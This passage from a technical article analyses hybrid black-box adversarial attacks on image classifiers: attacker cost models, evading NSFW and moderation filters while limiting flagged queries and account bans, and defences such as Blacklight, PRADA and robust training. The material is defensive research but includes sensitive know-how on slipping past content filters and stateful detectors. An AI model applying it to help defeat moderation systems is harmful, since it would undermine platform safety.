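Suppose, purely for illustration, that victims notice 30% of hybrid attacks, establish the method in 20% of those, and publish 20% of the cases they understand. The chance that any one attack becomes a public case is then

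r = 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.012

If n attacks have taken place and each has a chance r of becoming public, the chance that none has become public is (1 − r)ⁿ. This is 79% for 20 attacks and about 3% for 300. With these figures, the lack of public cases is good evidence against widespread use but hardly any evidence against occasional use.

Real values for these probabilities are hard to find. Grosse and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 100, how likely they would be to notice an attack. The answers averaged 50 but varied widely, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to analyse. A hybrid attack is probably less likely to be noticed than a pure query search, because the attacker prepares most of it on their own machine, where the victim has no records, and may then send only a few queries that look like ordinary use.

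Simple tactics are also easier for investigators to recognise, which may bias the evidence that Apruzzese and colleagues collected. But this bias doesn't explain why the simple tactics work. As long as they work, few offenders have reason to spend time on substitute models, which is stronger evidence that hybrid attacks are rare than the lack of reports is.

The claim that real attackers are likely to use hybrids is plausible for only a small share of them, those who have decided to attack the model itself and can't obtain it. The Proofpoint researchers were in this position and built a substitute from the filter's answers. Raff and colleagues expect this group to grow if companies improve their other security and leave the model as the easiest way in. They consider governments, banks and companies that supply models to others the most likely targets.

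## What a campaign costs the attacker

A hybrid attacker saves queries by doing more work offline, so making fewer queries doesn't necessarily mean using fewer resources overall. Some queries are also riskier than others. A platform that removes forbidden pictures may suspend an account after a few flagged queries, while the same account can post thousands of harmless pictures.

### A simple cost model

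Suppose an attacker wants N successful adversarial examples and can use the same substitute for all of them. The average cost of each success is

K/N + (a·m + b·q + c·r) / s

K is the fixed cost of the substitute. The terms in brackets are costs per seed. The attacker crafts m candidates at a each, sends q queries at b each, and pays an extra c for each of the r queries that the target flags. Dividing by s, the share of seeds on which the attack succeeds, accounts for the cost of the seeds on which it fails.

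| Term | What it covers | What published studies measure |
|---|---|---|
| K | Data, labels, training and the attacker's own labour | Occasionally the training time, rarely the money |
| a·m | Local computing | Sometimes the running time |
| b·q | Service charges | Almost always q, rarely b |
| c·r | Blocked or suspended accounts | r in a few label-only studies since 2023; c is a guess |
| s | Failed attempts | Almost always |

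Most of an attacker's queries can go to seeds on which the attack fails. In the 2019 hybrid study by Suya and colleagues, NES without a substitute used an average of 3,901 queries per seed against the robust digit classifier. It succeeded on fewer than 5% of seeds, so the average per success was 83,881 queries.

### Pricing the ImageNet results

The same study's ImageNet figures for NES are illustrative, but they come from a local model. An attack on a commercial service would probably need more queries.

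AWS's *Amazon Rekognition pricing* lists $0.0010 per picture for the first million pictures in a month. For local computing, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median rent of $1.60 an hour for graphics processors released from 2020 to 2023. Each candidate took 100 steps on three substitutes, which would cost 2.7 cents at a generous allowance of one minute. The table leaves out K and any added cost of flagged queries.

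| Attack | Seeds that succeed | Candidates per success | Queries per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer only, one test per seed | 3.4% | 29 | 29 | $0.81 |
| Query search only | 100% | 0 | 18,797 | $18.80 |
| Hybrid | 100% | 1 | 14,430 | $14.46 |

Transfer alone is by far the cheapest attack per success, but an attacker with 100 photographs would succeed with only about three. It is also the only one of the three attacks in which local computing costs more than the queries.

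Compared with the query search, the hybrid saves 4,367 queries per success, worth $4.37. After the 2.7 cents for the candidate, $4.34 remains to pay for the substitute. The attacker therefore breaks even after

N* = K / (4,367·b − a)

successes. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* lists $1.50 per 1,000 pictures after the first 1,000 each month, which makes the saved queries worth $6.55. The table shows the break-even point for three assumed substitute costs.

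| Assumed cost of the substitute | Successes needed at AWS's price | Successes needed at Google's price |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 3 | 2 |
| $1,000 | 231 | 154 |
| $9,000 | 2,074 | 1,380 |

These sums are small because queries are cheap, but time may matter more to some attackers. Wu and colleagues reported that cloud services took 0.5 to 2 seconds per answer. At that rate, 4,367 queries sent one after another take between 36 minutes and about two and a half hours.

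A substitute also saves the attacker less when the query search is better. Krone and colleagues' attack averaged 107 queries per picture on CIFAR10, so a substitute that removed all of them would save 11 cents per picture.

### What the substitute costs

Suya and colleagues downloaded their ImageNet substitutes, so K was close to zero and their hybrid attack was cheaper from the first success. An attacker still has to set up the downloaded models, but anyone who can run a hybrid attack can do that quickly.

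Training costs more, although the computing may be affordable. The Simulator Attack took 72 hours to train on one graphics processor, which would cost about $115 at Sarı's median rental price. Against its hardest CIFAR10 target, it saved 59 queries per image, or about six cents at AWS's price. At that rate, the attacker would have to fool the target on nearly 2,000 images to recover the cost of training.

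Data can cost far more than computing. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020), a study of models that attackers can copy from mobile apps, cites prices of $0.012 to $0.84 for labelling one object. For a face database of 750,000 images, the labels alone would cost at least $9,000, the highest figure in the table above. The study estimates that developing such a model would cost $772,040 in total, including five engineers for a year, data storage and training. An attacker who had to spend that much would need about 178,000 successes to recover the money from saved queries. This is an upper extreme, because a substitute doesn't have to be as good as a commercial product.

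The attacker can instead get labels from the target, sometimes very cheaply. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) reports a substitute for a commercial service that recognises NSFW pictures ("not safe for work", mainly nudity and sexual content). Building it took 1,080 queries and cost $1.30, and it agreed with the service on 91.5% of pictures. The same number of randomly chosen pictures gave only 50.25% agreement. The study did not measure how well candidates transferred.

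An attacker with no suitable pictures has to generate them, and then the queries become expensive. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, the method that generated all its own training pictures used more than ten million queries. Ten million queries in one month would cost $7,200 at AWS's rates, even with volume discounts. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) finds that copying a CIFAR10 model without data stops being cost-effective once the owner charges even a minimal price per query. That paper counts copying as cost-effective if it costs less than developing a model, whereas a hybrid attacker needs the copy to save enough queries later.

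Two other studies of model copying help show when K is high. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), copying works very well for an attacker who knows the target's task and has enough unlabelled data like the target's. It works less well when the service withholds its full list of scores. *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction* (2024) says that sophisticated copying methods often require more expertise than training a model from scratch, and that earlier work exaggerated their cost-effectiveness. It also presents a more efficient method and concludes that the threat remains significant.

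Unusual targets raise the fixed cost because the attacker can't rely on an ordinary public model. Against the robust CIFAR10 target, ordinary substitutes saved about five cents' worth of NES queries per success. Robust substitutes saved $2.37 worth, but the researchers had to train them adversarially. If robust models for the same task are already public, the attacker avoids most of this extra cost.

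Working locally isn't always cheaper than paying the service. *Steal Now and Attack Later* (2024) compares using a local model with querying Google's service to collect material for an attack on object detectors, which needs about 500 images. It puts the cost of a rented processor at under $3 and Google's charge at $1.50 per 1,000 requests, or 75 cents for 500. The paper still concludes that the local model is clearly more economical. Unless each image needs several requests, the local model's advantage is speed, since it takes under an hour, compared with about two for the service.

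### How the attacker's goal changes the answer

If an attacker needs one particular photograph to work, N is 1 and the attacker spends the whole fixed cost on that photograph. At AWS's price, a substitute is then worth at most $4.34 on average, so in practice it has to be free.

An attacker who will accept a success on any of 100 photographs can spend more on a substitute. With seeds ranked by expected difficulty, Suya and colleagues' attack with AutoZOOM needed 28 queries for the first success and 39 for the first two, and those 39 queries cost four cents. Ranking the seeds requires a candidate for every photograph, which would add $2.67 of computing. The first success would cost about $19 using NES alone, so the substitute is worth up to about $16 to this attacker. The advantage ends once the direct transfers run out, and five successes took 18,351 queries.

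An attacker who wants a steady supply of adversarial examples can spread K over many successes. If seeds are plentiful, this attacker does better to skip the hybrid's search, because another success costs 81 cents by transfer and about $15 by searching from a failed candidate. The savings from using transfer alone instead of the query search would cover a $1,000 substitute after 56 successes, which would take about 1,650 seeds. The hybrid's search makes sense when seeds are limited or the attacker needs particular ones to succeed.

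A steady supply also depends on the target staying the same. If the operator replaces the model and the old substitute stops working well, the attacker incurs some or all of K again. N should therefore count only the successes the attacker can expect before that happens.

### When flagged queries cost more

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that total queries are the wrong measure when the target exists to filter out bad content. They propose that attackers minimise

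cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged

where c₀ is the base cost of any query and c_flagged the added cost of a flagged one. These are the b and c of the model above. What the picture really shows doesn't matter. If a filter mistakes a puppy for nudity, that query is flagged, while a successful adversarial example is not.

As of 2023, Facebook restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but allowed 1,000 photographs in an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day. A rough guess based on these limits is that one account could make 1,000 to 10,000 times as many ordinary queries as flagged ones.

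Existing label-only attacks do badly by this measure. On ImageNet, with the seed's own label standing in for the forbidden class, 50% to 84% of their queries were flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues modified several of these attacks and reduced flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The modified attacks needed more queries overall, 2.1 to 3.4 times as many under a limit on the change to each pixel and 350 to 1,420 times as many under a limit on the Euclidean size of the change.

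The table gives three of the ImageNet results. The last column, calculated from them, shows how much extra a flagged query must cost, as a multiple of the base cost, before the modified attack becomes cheaper than the original. It gives a range because the paper sometimes applies the increases to all queries and sometimes only to unflagged ones.

| Attack | Flagged queries, original | Flagged queries, modified | Increase in queries | Added cost needed, as a multiple of c₀ |
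|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS (pixel limit) | 244 | 103 | 3.4-fold | 0.4 to 6 |
| OPT (Euclidean limit) | 4,975 | 686 | 352-fold | 390 to 800 |
| HopSkipJump (Euclidean limit) | 953 | 611 | 1,419-fold | 3,300 to 7,300 |

The modified RayS is worthwhile on almost any platform that penalises flagged queries. For HopSkipJump, the required multiple falls within the researchers' range of 1,000 to 10,000, so it is unclear whether the modification is worthwhile. The 7.3-fold reduction for OPT is misleadingly large because the original OPT was inefficient. The best comparison is with unmodified HopSkipJump, which made only 953 flagged queries, and it gives a 1.4-fold reduction.

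*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* tested the RayS attack on 200 pictures with a commercial NSFW detector. The original attack needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the modified version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. If seven flagged queries use up an account, as under Meta's rules, the original would need 25 accounts and the modified version 12. The detector itself imposed no such penalty. The paper reports a 1.21-fold increase in total queries, but its counts imply 1.38-fold. The changes to the pictures were large enough to notice.

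Debenedetti and colleagues describe transfer attacks as perfectly stealthy because they make no flagged queries. But a hybrid attacker tests candidates on the target, and if the target is a filter, each failed candidate is a flagged query. If each candidate gets through with probability p, independently of the others, the attacker makes (1 − p)/p flagged queries per success on average. This is about 0.3 if p is 76.6%, the rate Shen and colleagues measured for single candidates on a local model, and 19 if p is 5%.

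A search with confidence scores is much worse, because it usually starts from the forbidden picture and stays on the flagged side until it succeeds. Suppose an account costs $1 and lasts for seven flagged queries, so each flagged query adds about 14 cents. If the target would have flagged all 4,367 queries that the ImageNet hybrid saves, the saving rises from $4.37 to $628 per success, and a $1,000 substitute pays for itself after two successes. But the hybrid's remaining 14,430 queries would still cost over $2,000 per success, so the attacker would do better to spend more on the substitute and test only a few good candidates.

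Training the substitute on the filter's answers has the same problem, because it also requires labelled examples of forbidden pictures. If a platform with Meta's rules flagged half of the 1,080 queries used to train the $1.30 substitute, the attacker would use up 78 accounts.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that ordinary queries also have a cost. They estimate that the earlier modified attacks can make about a million ordinary queries for every 100 flagged ones. On X (formerly Twitter), the flagged queries might use up ten accounts, but at 2,400 posts per account per day, the ordinary ones would take about 400 accounts. That figure assumes the attacker makes all the queries in one day. An attacker who could wait about six weeks might need only ten accounts. Their own attacks adjust to any ratio between the two costs, and lower the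 total cost by up to 40% in some settings.

Both papers weight every flagged query equally. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that even the few hundred flagged queries left after Debenedetti and colleagues' changes are more than enough to alert a defender. If the defender then investigates and blocks the whole campaign, the last flagged query hurts the attacker far more than the first.

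## What the defender can see and change

An operator can investigate an attack only if some of it reaches the target, and a hybrid attacker does much of the work on a substitute model. The table shows the attack as the operator sees it.

| Stage | What reaches the target | What might look unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Download a substitute and craft candidates | Nothing | Nothing |
| Train a substitute on the target's answers | Hundreds or thousands of varied pictures | The volume, and sometimes the distances between the pictures |
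| Test one candidate | One picture | At most the picture itself |
| Test candidates from different seeds | Unrelated pictures | The pictures themselves, or a run of flagged queries |
| Test several candidates from one seed | A few near-copies | Their similarity |
| Run a query search | Hundreds or thousands of near-copies | Their similarity and the volume |

The operator can look for patterns across many queries or for signs of tampering in a single image. Each requires a different detector, and one may miss an attack that the other would easily catch.

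### Comparing each query with earlier ones

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, from 2019, proposed the first approach as a new class of defence. A stateful detector works roughly as follows:

1. It reduces each incoming picture to a short fingerprint, chosen so that near-copies have similar fingerprints.
2. It compares the fingerprint with those it has stored from earlier queries.
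3. It counts the close matches, or measures the distance to the closest ones.
4. If the result crosses a threshold, the system acts, for instance by refusing to answer or suspending the account.

A defender can detect a query search by looking for almost identical pictures, which ordinary customers rarely send but a query search can hardly avoid sending. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found in *Blacklight* that consecutive queries in attacks on an ImageNet model were 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly chosen pairs of photographs.

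The 2019 detector used a neural network to compute its fingerprints. Comparing them was slow, so it cleared its memory after each detection. Blacklight uses hashing instead. A hash function turns any input into a random-looking number, and even a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one.

For a CIFAR10 picture, Blacklight first rounds the pixel values in steps of 50 on the 0-to-255 scale, which removes many small changes. It then lays the 3,072 values out in a row and hashes every run of 20 neighbouring values, together with a secret number. This gives 3,053 hashes, and the top 50 in numerical order become the fingerprint. A change to one rounded value affects at most 20 hashes, because only the runs that contain it are hashed differently. Blacklight flags a picture if it shares more than 25 of its 50 hashes with any single earlier picture.

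Suppose D of the N hashes differ between two pictures. If S is the length of the fingerprint and T the threshold, the chance that Blacklight flags the pair is at most

Σₖ C(N − D, k) · C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), for k from T + 1 to S

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With Blacklight's settings, the bound is about 0.1% if the pictures have 30% of their hashes in common, 44% if they have half and 99.8% if they have 70%. Measured rates on CIFAR10 were close to the bound, so the detector separates near-copies from other pictures quite sharply.

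The table compares the two detectors on CIFAR10. The last two columns show how many attacks still succeeded when the system rejected every flagged query and the attacker kept going, up to 100,000 queries.

| Query search | Queries before detection, 2019 detector | Queries before detection, Blacklight | Attack queries flagged, 2019 detector | Attack queries flagged, Blacklight | Attacks that succeeded, 2019 detector | Attacks that succeeded, Blacklight |
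|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 52 | 2 | 1.8% | 98.4% | 97% | 0% |
| NES, labels only | 52 | 2 | 1.3% | 98.4% | 85% | 0% |
| ECO, with scores | 53 | 2 | 1.8% | 99.6% | 78% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump, labels only | 52 | 6 | 1.7% | 96.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack, labels only | 54 | 28 | 1.0% | 68.8% | 82% | 0% |

Both detectors detected every attack, but the 2019 detector hardly slowed a persistent attacker. It needed about 52 queries to react and then started over, so it could flag at most about one query in 52, or 1.9%. It relies on the operator to end the attack by banning the account. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has more accounts, so their detector, Blacklight, compares queries across all customers and rejects each one it flags. An honest customer flagged by mistake then loses one answer instead of an account.

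Blacklight's false alarm rate was below 0.1% on the standard test sets for all four tasks. At that rate, a service that receives a million pictures a day would wrongly reject up to 1,000 of them. The number could be higher if customers often upload several frames of the same scene, because standard test sets consist mostly of distinct pictures. The fingerprints take little storage, about two gigabytes per million. In the 2022 version of the work, Li and colleagues also applied the method to text classifiers.

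### Why a single test gets through

Suppose a detector reacts when a new picture has three close matches in its store. The attacker's first candidate from the beagle photograph has no matches, the second has one and the third has two. The fourth has three, but the attacker has already received three answers. In general, the attacker gets k answers before a detector that requires k matches can react. Even with k = 1, the detector can't react to the first candidate, because the store has nothing to match it with.

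If the transfer rate is p, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the detector reacts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, by the earlier formula for repeated tests.

| Transfer rate | Detector needs 1 match | Detector needs 3 matches | Detector needs 50 matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 92% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | over 99.9% |
| 76.6% | 77% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The last row uses the rate that Shen and colleagues measured for single candidates on a local ImageNet model. The columns for 3 and 50 matches overstate the attacker's chances, since candidates from one seed tend to fail together. But an attacker who accepts any successful picture can make each candidate from a different seed, so that they don't match one another.

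Blacklight needs only one match to detect an attack, and Li and colleagues tested it on much shorter attacks. They kept only ten evenly spaced queries from each recorded query search. Blacklight still detected 91% to 100% of the shortened searches for three of the attack methods, but only 48% for Boundary Attack and 31% for the label-only version of NES. They also simulated an attacker who knew the target's exact gradient and ran PGD with one query per step. Blacklight detected 81% of these attacks, which took 3.1 queries on average.

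That is about the length of some real hybrid attacks. BASES averaged two or three queries on ordinary ImageNet models, and its first candidate often succeeded, which Blacklight could not have prevented. Blacklight should do much better against the hybrid of Suya and colleagues, which falls back on a long search. If Blacklight stopped every search, that attacker would succeed only through direct transfers, on 63.6% of seeds on CIFAR10 and 3.4% on ImageNet. A stateful detector's protection against a hybrid therefore depends mostly on how well the candidates transfer, which the detector doesn't affect.

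### Noticing that someone is training a substitute

Pictures sent to train a substitute are usually too varied to count as near-copies. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) instead measures the distance from each new picture a customer sends to the nearest of that customer's stored pictures with the same predicted label. With natural pictures, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Papernot and colleagues' method makes each new picture by changing the pixel values of an earlier one by a fixed amount, so many of the new pictures end up at much the same distance, which creates a spike in the curve. For a digit of 784 values and a step of 0.1, the Euclidean distance between the new picture and the earlier one is up to 0.1 × √784 = 2.8.

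PRADA measures how well the distances fit a bell curve with the Shapiro-Wilk statistic:

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in increasing order, x̄ is their average and the aᵢ are constants derived from the normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed. PRADA raises an alarm if W falls below a threshold δ, but it starts testing only once it has more than 100 distances from a customer, because W is unreliable for small samples.

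The table gives the number of queries before detection. T-RND is an extraction attack that Juuti and colleagues developed. The line search is an older method that begins with thousands of random pictures.

| Target and threshold | False alarms | Papernot and colleagues' method | T-RND | Line search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, δ = 0.96 | 0.0% | 120 | 130 | 5,560 |
| Road signs, δ = 0.87 | 0.0% | 430 | Missed | 5,020 |
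| Road signs, δ = 0.94 | 0.1% | 430 | 440 | 5,020 |

PRADA mostly raised the alarm soon after the attacker switched to constructed pictures. With Papernot and colleagues' method and T-RND, the attacker switched from natural pictures after about 100 queries for digits and 430 for road signs. With the line search, the attacker switched from random pictures after 5,000 queries. The full attacks with Papernot and colleagues' method would have taken 1,600 queries for digits and 6,680 for road signs, so PRADA stopped them before most of the training had taken place.

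Each false alarm rate is the share of 50-query blocks from simulated honest customers that set off at least one alarm. The 0.1% in the last row excludes one kind of customer, a self-driving car that photographs the same sign 30 times as it approaches. These sequences don't follow a bell curve either, so they caused many false alarms at the stricter threshold. Lowering the threshold avoids this, but PRADA then misses T-RND. Juuti and colleagues accept that PRADA may not be reliable enough for every use.

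PRADA also depends on the attacker constructing pictures. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA is insensitive to copying methods such as KnockoffNets, which send pictures from an existing dataset. PRADA would probably miss SemiAdv too, since that attacker sends each natural picture once. If the attacker downloads a substitute, PRADA has nothing to examine.

Attackers who adapt their queries to a particular stateful detector have defeated published ones, as Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) note in *How stealthy is stealthy?*

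### Examining the altered picture

In the same study, Panebianco and colleagues tested the other kind of detection, which looks for signs of tampering in a single picture. They used three query searches and their own attack, ECLIPSE, to make an ImageNet-type classifier label photographs of cats as dogs. For each attack, they trained a detector to tell 150 altered pictures from originals by their frequencies, meaning how much of a picture is broad shading and how much is fine detail. They also asked 127 people to rate how altered each picture looked.

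The AUC in the table is the chance that the detector scores a random altered picture as more suspicious than a random original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Attack | AUC of the detector | Altered pictures detected | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 0.50 | 1% | 63% |
| SimBA | 0.63 | 26% | 27% |
| SimBA-DCT | 0.73 | 47% | 82% |
| Square Attack | 0.96 | 91% | 9% |

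Square Attack's coloured squares were easy for both software and people to notice. SimBA-DCT's smooth patterns fooled most people, but the detector found almost half of them. Each detector was trained on examples of the attack it was meant to detect, an advantage that a real operator would lack. The survey used pictures with half the pixel limit of the detector test, so the last column isn't strictly comparable with the others.

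ECLIPSE is a hybrid attack that uses a substitute to map which parts of the cat matter most for the classification, then concentrates its queries there. Compared with the attack without it, the substitute reduced the median number of queries from 9,880 to 8,125 and made the final picture harder to detect, lowering the detector's AUC from 0.71 to 0.50.

But the AUC of 0.50 applies only to an operator who examines pictures one at a time, and the attack as a whole may not be stealthy. The attacker sends thousands of versions of one cat photograph, which is the pattern Blacklight is designed to detect. Panebianco and colleagues counted the queries but ran no stateful detector against them. They acknowledge that an attacker would need several accounts and a more complicated way of distributing the requests, but say this doesn't drastically reduce the attack's feasibility. That claim is hard to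 judge without a test.

An operator can also disrupt the perturbation without detecting it, for example with JPEG compression. The study's conclusion reports "adversarial success in 89% of cases" for ECLIPSE after compression. That figure counts pictures whose score for "dog" fell by less than 0.3. Since ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score passes 0.5, many of these pictures may no longer have been classified as dogs. By the study's stricter measure, a loss of less than 0.05, the success rate was 19% for ECLIPSE, 15% for Square Attack, and 1% to 2% for the two versions of SimBA.

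### Raising the attacker's costs

Operators can also make an attack require more queries, whether or not they detect it, for example by returning only the label. In Li and colleagues' tests without any defence, NES took a median of 1,961 queries on CIFAR10 with scores and 6,447 with labels alone. On ImageNet, it took a median of 10,213 with scores, while fewer than half of the label-only attacks finished within 100,000. But a better label-only search largely removes this protection. HopSkipJump took a median of 957 queries on CIFAR10 and 12,625 on ImageNet, although with a different measure of perturbation size.

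Withholding scores also makes substitutes somewhat worse. In every setup that Juuti and colleagues tried, adversarial examples transferred better from substitutes trained on scores than from those trained on labels, even though both kinds agreed with the target about equally often. According to *D-ADD*, keeping the scores but adding noise that never changes the top label offers almost no protection against an attacker who copies the model from labels alone, because that attacker ignores the scores.

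If the defender returns only labels, a hybrid attacker loses the guidance that scores give, but a label still shows when a candidate has worked, as it did in Shen and colleagues' attacks on four commercial services. Honest customers also lose information they may need.

Rate limits likewise affect the long stages most. With a limit of 1,000 queries a day, the 14,430 queries that the 2019 hybrid averaged per success on ImageNet would take 15 days, and Papernot and colleagues' 6,400 training queries would take a week. Three queries for BASES would still take a few seconds. Such a limit applies per account, so it works only if new accounts are hard to get. An operator can ask for a payment card or proof of identity, or count queries across accounts that appear to belong together. Asking for a card or identification also deters some honest customers.

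An operator can easily keep the model's design secret. Juuti and colleagues trained substitutes of five designs against digit classifiers of the same five designs. In 19 of the 20 combinations where the designs differed, untargeted adversarial examples transferred less well than when the designs matched. Because the substitutes were trained from scratch, the result may not carry over to an attacker with 20 downloaded ImageNet models, some of which probably resemble the target.

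Robust training is the usual measure that acts most directly on the first candidate. It makes the model itself harder to fool, whether or not the attacker prepared the picture offline. Its main drawbacks are some loss of accuracy and a lot of computing. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* puts the computing at up to 40 hours on a graphics processor per model, and looks for a method that needs less.

### A setting that helps against one attack and hurts against the other

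One study examined the ordinary settings of training, especially the learning rate, which controls how far the model's parameters move at each step. A high learning rate tends to produce a smooth model, whose gradient changes slowly as the image changes. With a low learning rate, the gradient changes more abruptly.

A target model whose output changes abruptly is harder to attack by transfer, because substitutes are usually smooth and their gradients more closely resemble those of a smooth target. In one experiment, lowering the target's learning rate reduced the median cosine similarity between its gradients and a substitute's from about 0.25 to nearly zero.

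A query search works on the target itself, where abruptness can help the attacker. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise to change the label, g the gradient at the original picture and σ the largest curvature there, which is a measure of abruptness. The perturbation must then have a size of at least

c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³

A larger σ lowers this minimum, so a smaller change to the picture may be enough. The formula gives only a lower limit, so it doesn't prove that a smaller change will work.

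The theory for transfer is weaker. The paper derives an upper bound on the chance that an adversarial example transfers, and claims that the bound falls as the target becomes less smooth. But in the formula, higher curvature raises the bound, all else equal. The bound falls only if the gradients become dissimilar enough to outweigh this. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proof.

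In those experiments, the transfer attacker used ten substitutes together, and the query attacker ran Square Attack with 500 queries per picture. Both could change each pixel by up to 8/255. The table shows the percentage of pictures that a single CIFAR10 model still classified correctly.

| Learning rate | Unaltered pictures | After the transfer attack | After the query search |
|---|---|---|---|
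| 0.1 (the default) | 95 | 0 | 26 |
| 0.01 | 93 | 1 | 22 |
| 0.001 | 89 | 31 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 83 | 48 | 13 |

Reducing the learning rate to a thousandth of the default let the model resist the transfer attack on almost half the pictures, up from none. It also halved the model's resistance to the query search and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 12 points. The trade-off was much worse on ImageNet, and few operators would accept it. Reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raised accuracy under the transfer attack from 11% to 20%, but lowered it from 34% to 12% under the query search and from 69% to 47% on unaltered pictures.

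To find a compromise, the researchers searched 100 combinations of learning rate, batch size and two other settings for both high ordinary accuracy and a high score against whichever attack did more damage. They also tried targets that average the outputs of several models, sometimes training each model on a separate part of the data. The next table gives some of the results, again for CIFAR10 and in percent. The last row is calculated from the differences the paper reports.

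| Target | Unaltered pictures | After the transfer attack | After the query search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, average over the settings tried | 92 | 8 | 28 |
| One model, best compromise | 87 | 51 | 30 |
| Models on separate data, average over the settings tried | 86 | 43 | 39 |
| Five models on separate data, best compromise | 87 | 62 | 44 |
| Adversarially trained model | 86 | 69 | 68 |

For a single model, the compromise greatly improved resistance to transfer and slightly improved resistance to the search, but lowered accuracy by five points. It also shortened training from an average of 186 passes through the data to 41. The five models did even better, but much of their advantage came from splitting the data. Seven such models with the default settings reached 63% and 41%, with 86% on unaltered pictures, so an operator could get nearly the same result without tuning.

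Adversarial training still works clearly better than the tuned settings against both attacks, especially the query search, with almost no further loss of accuracy. The tuned settings make sense mainly for an operator who lacks the resources for adversarial training.

### Tests with both attacks at once

*Tuning for Two Adversaries* tested a transfer attack and a query search separately, but a hybrid attacker can use both. The five tuned models withstood the transfer attack on 62% of pictures and the query search on 44%. If an attacker tried one and then the other, the models could withstand both on at most 44% of pictures. If the two attacks failed independently, the figure would be 0.62 × 0.44, or about 27%. A hybrid that started its query search from the failed transfer candidates might lower the figure further, but it might also gain little, because a candidate made on smooth substitutes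 could be a poor starting point against an abrupt target.

Li and colleagues came closer to a defence against hybrids. They put Blacklight in front of three CIFAR10 models trained together on adversarial examples, so that robust training would handle transferred images and Blacklight would handle searches. The transfer attack never succeeded, and Blacklight detected the searches as well as before. But they again tested the two kinds of attack separately, and their transfer attack was Papernot and colleagues' early method, which is far weaker than current ones.

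ECLIPSE is the only true hybrid in these defence tests, and it was run only against a detector that examines each picture on its own. To find out whether Blacklight and robust training are enough together, an operator would have to run a current hybrid against a model protected by both. The operator would also have to count separately the attacks that succeed on the first query, because comparing queries with earlier ones cannot stop them.
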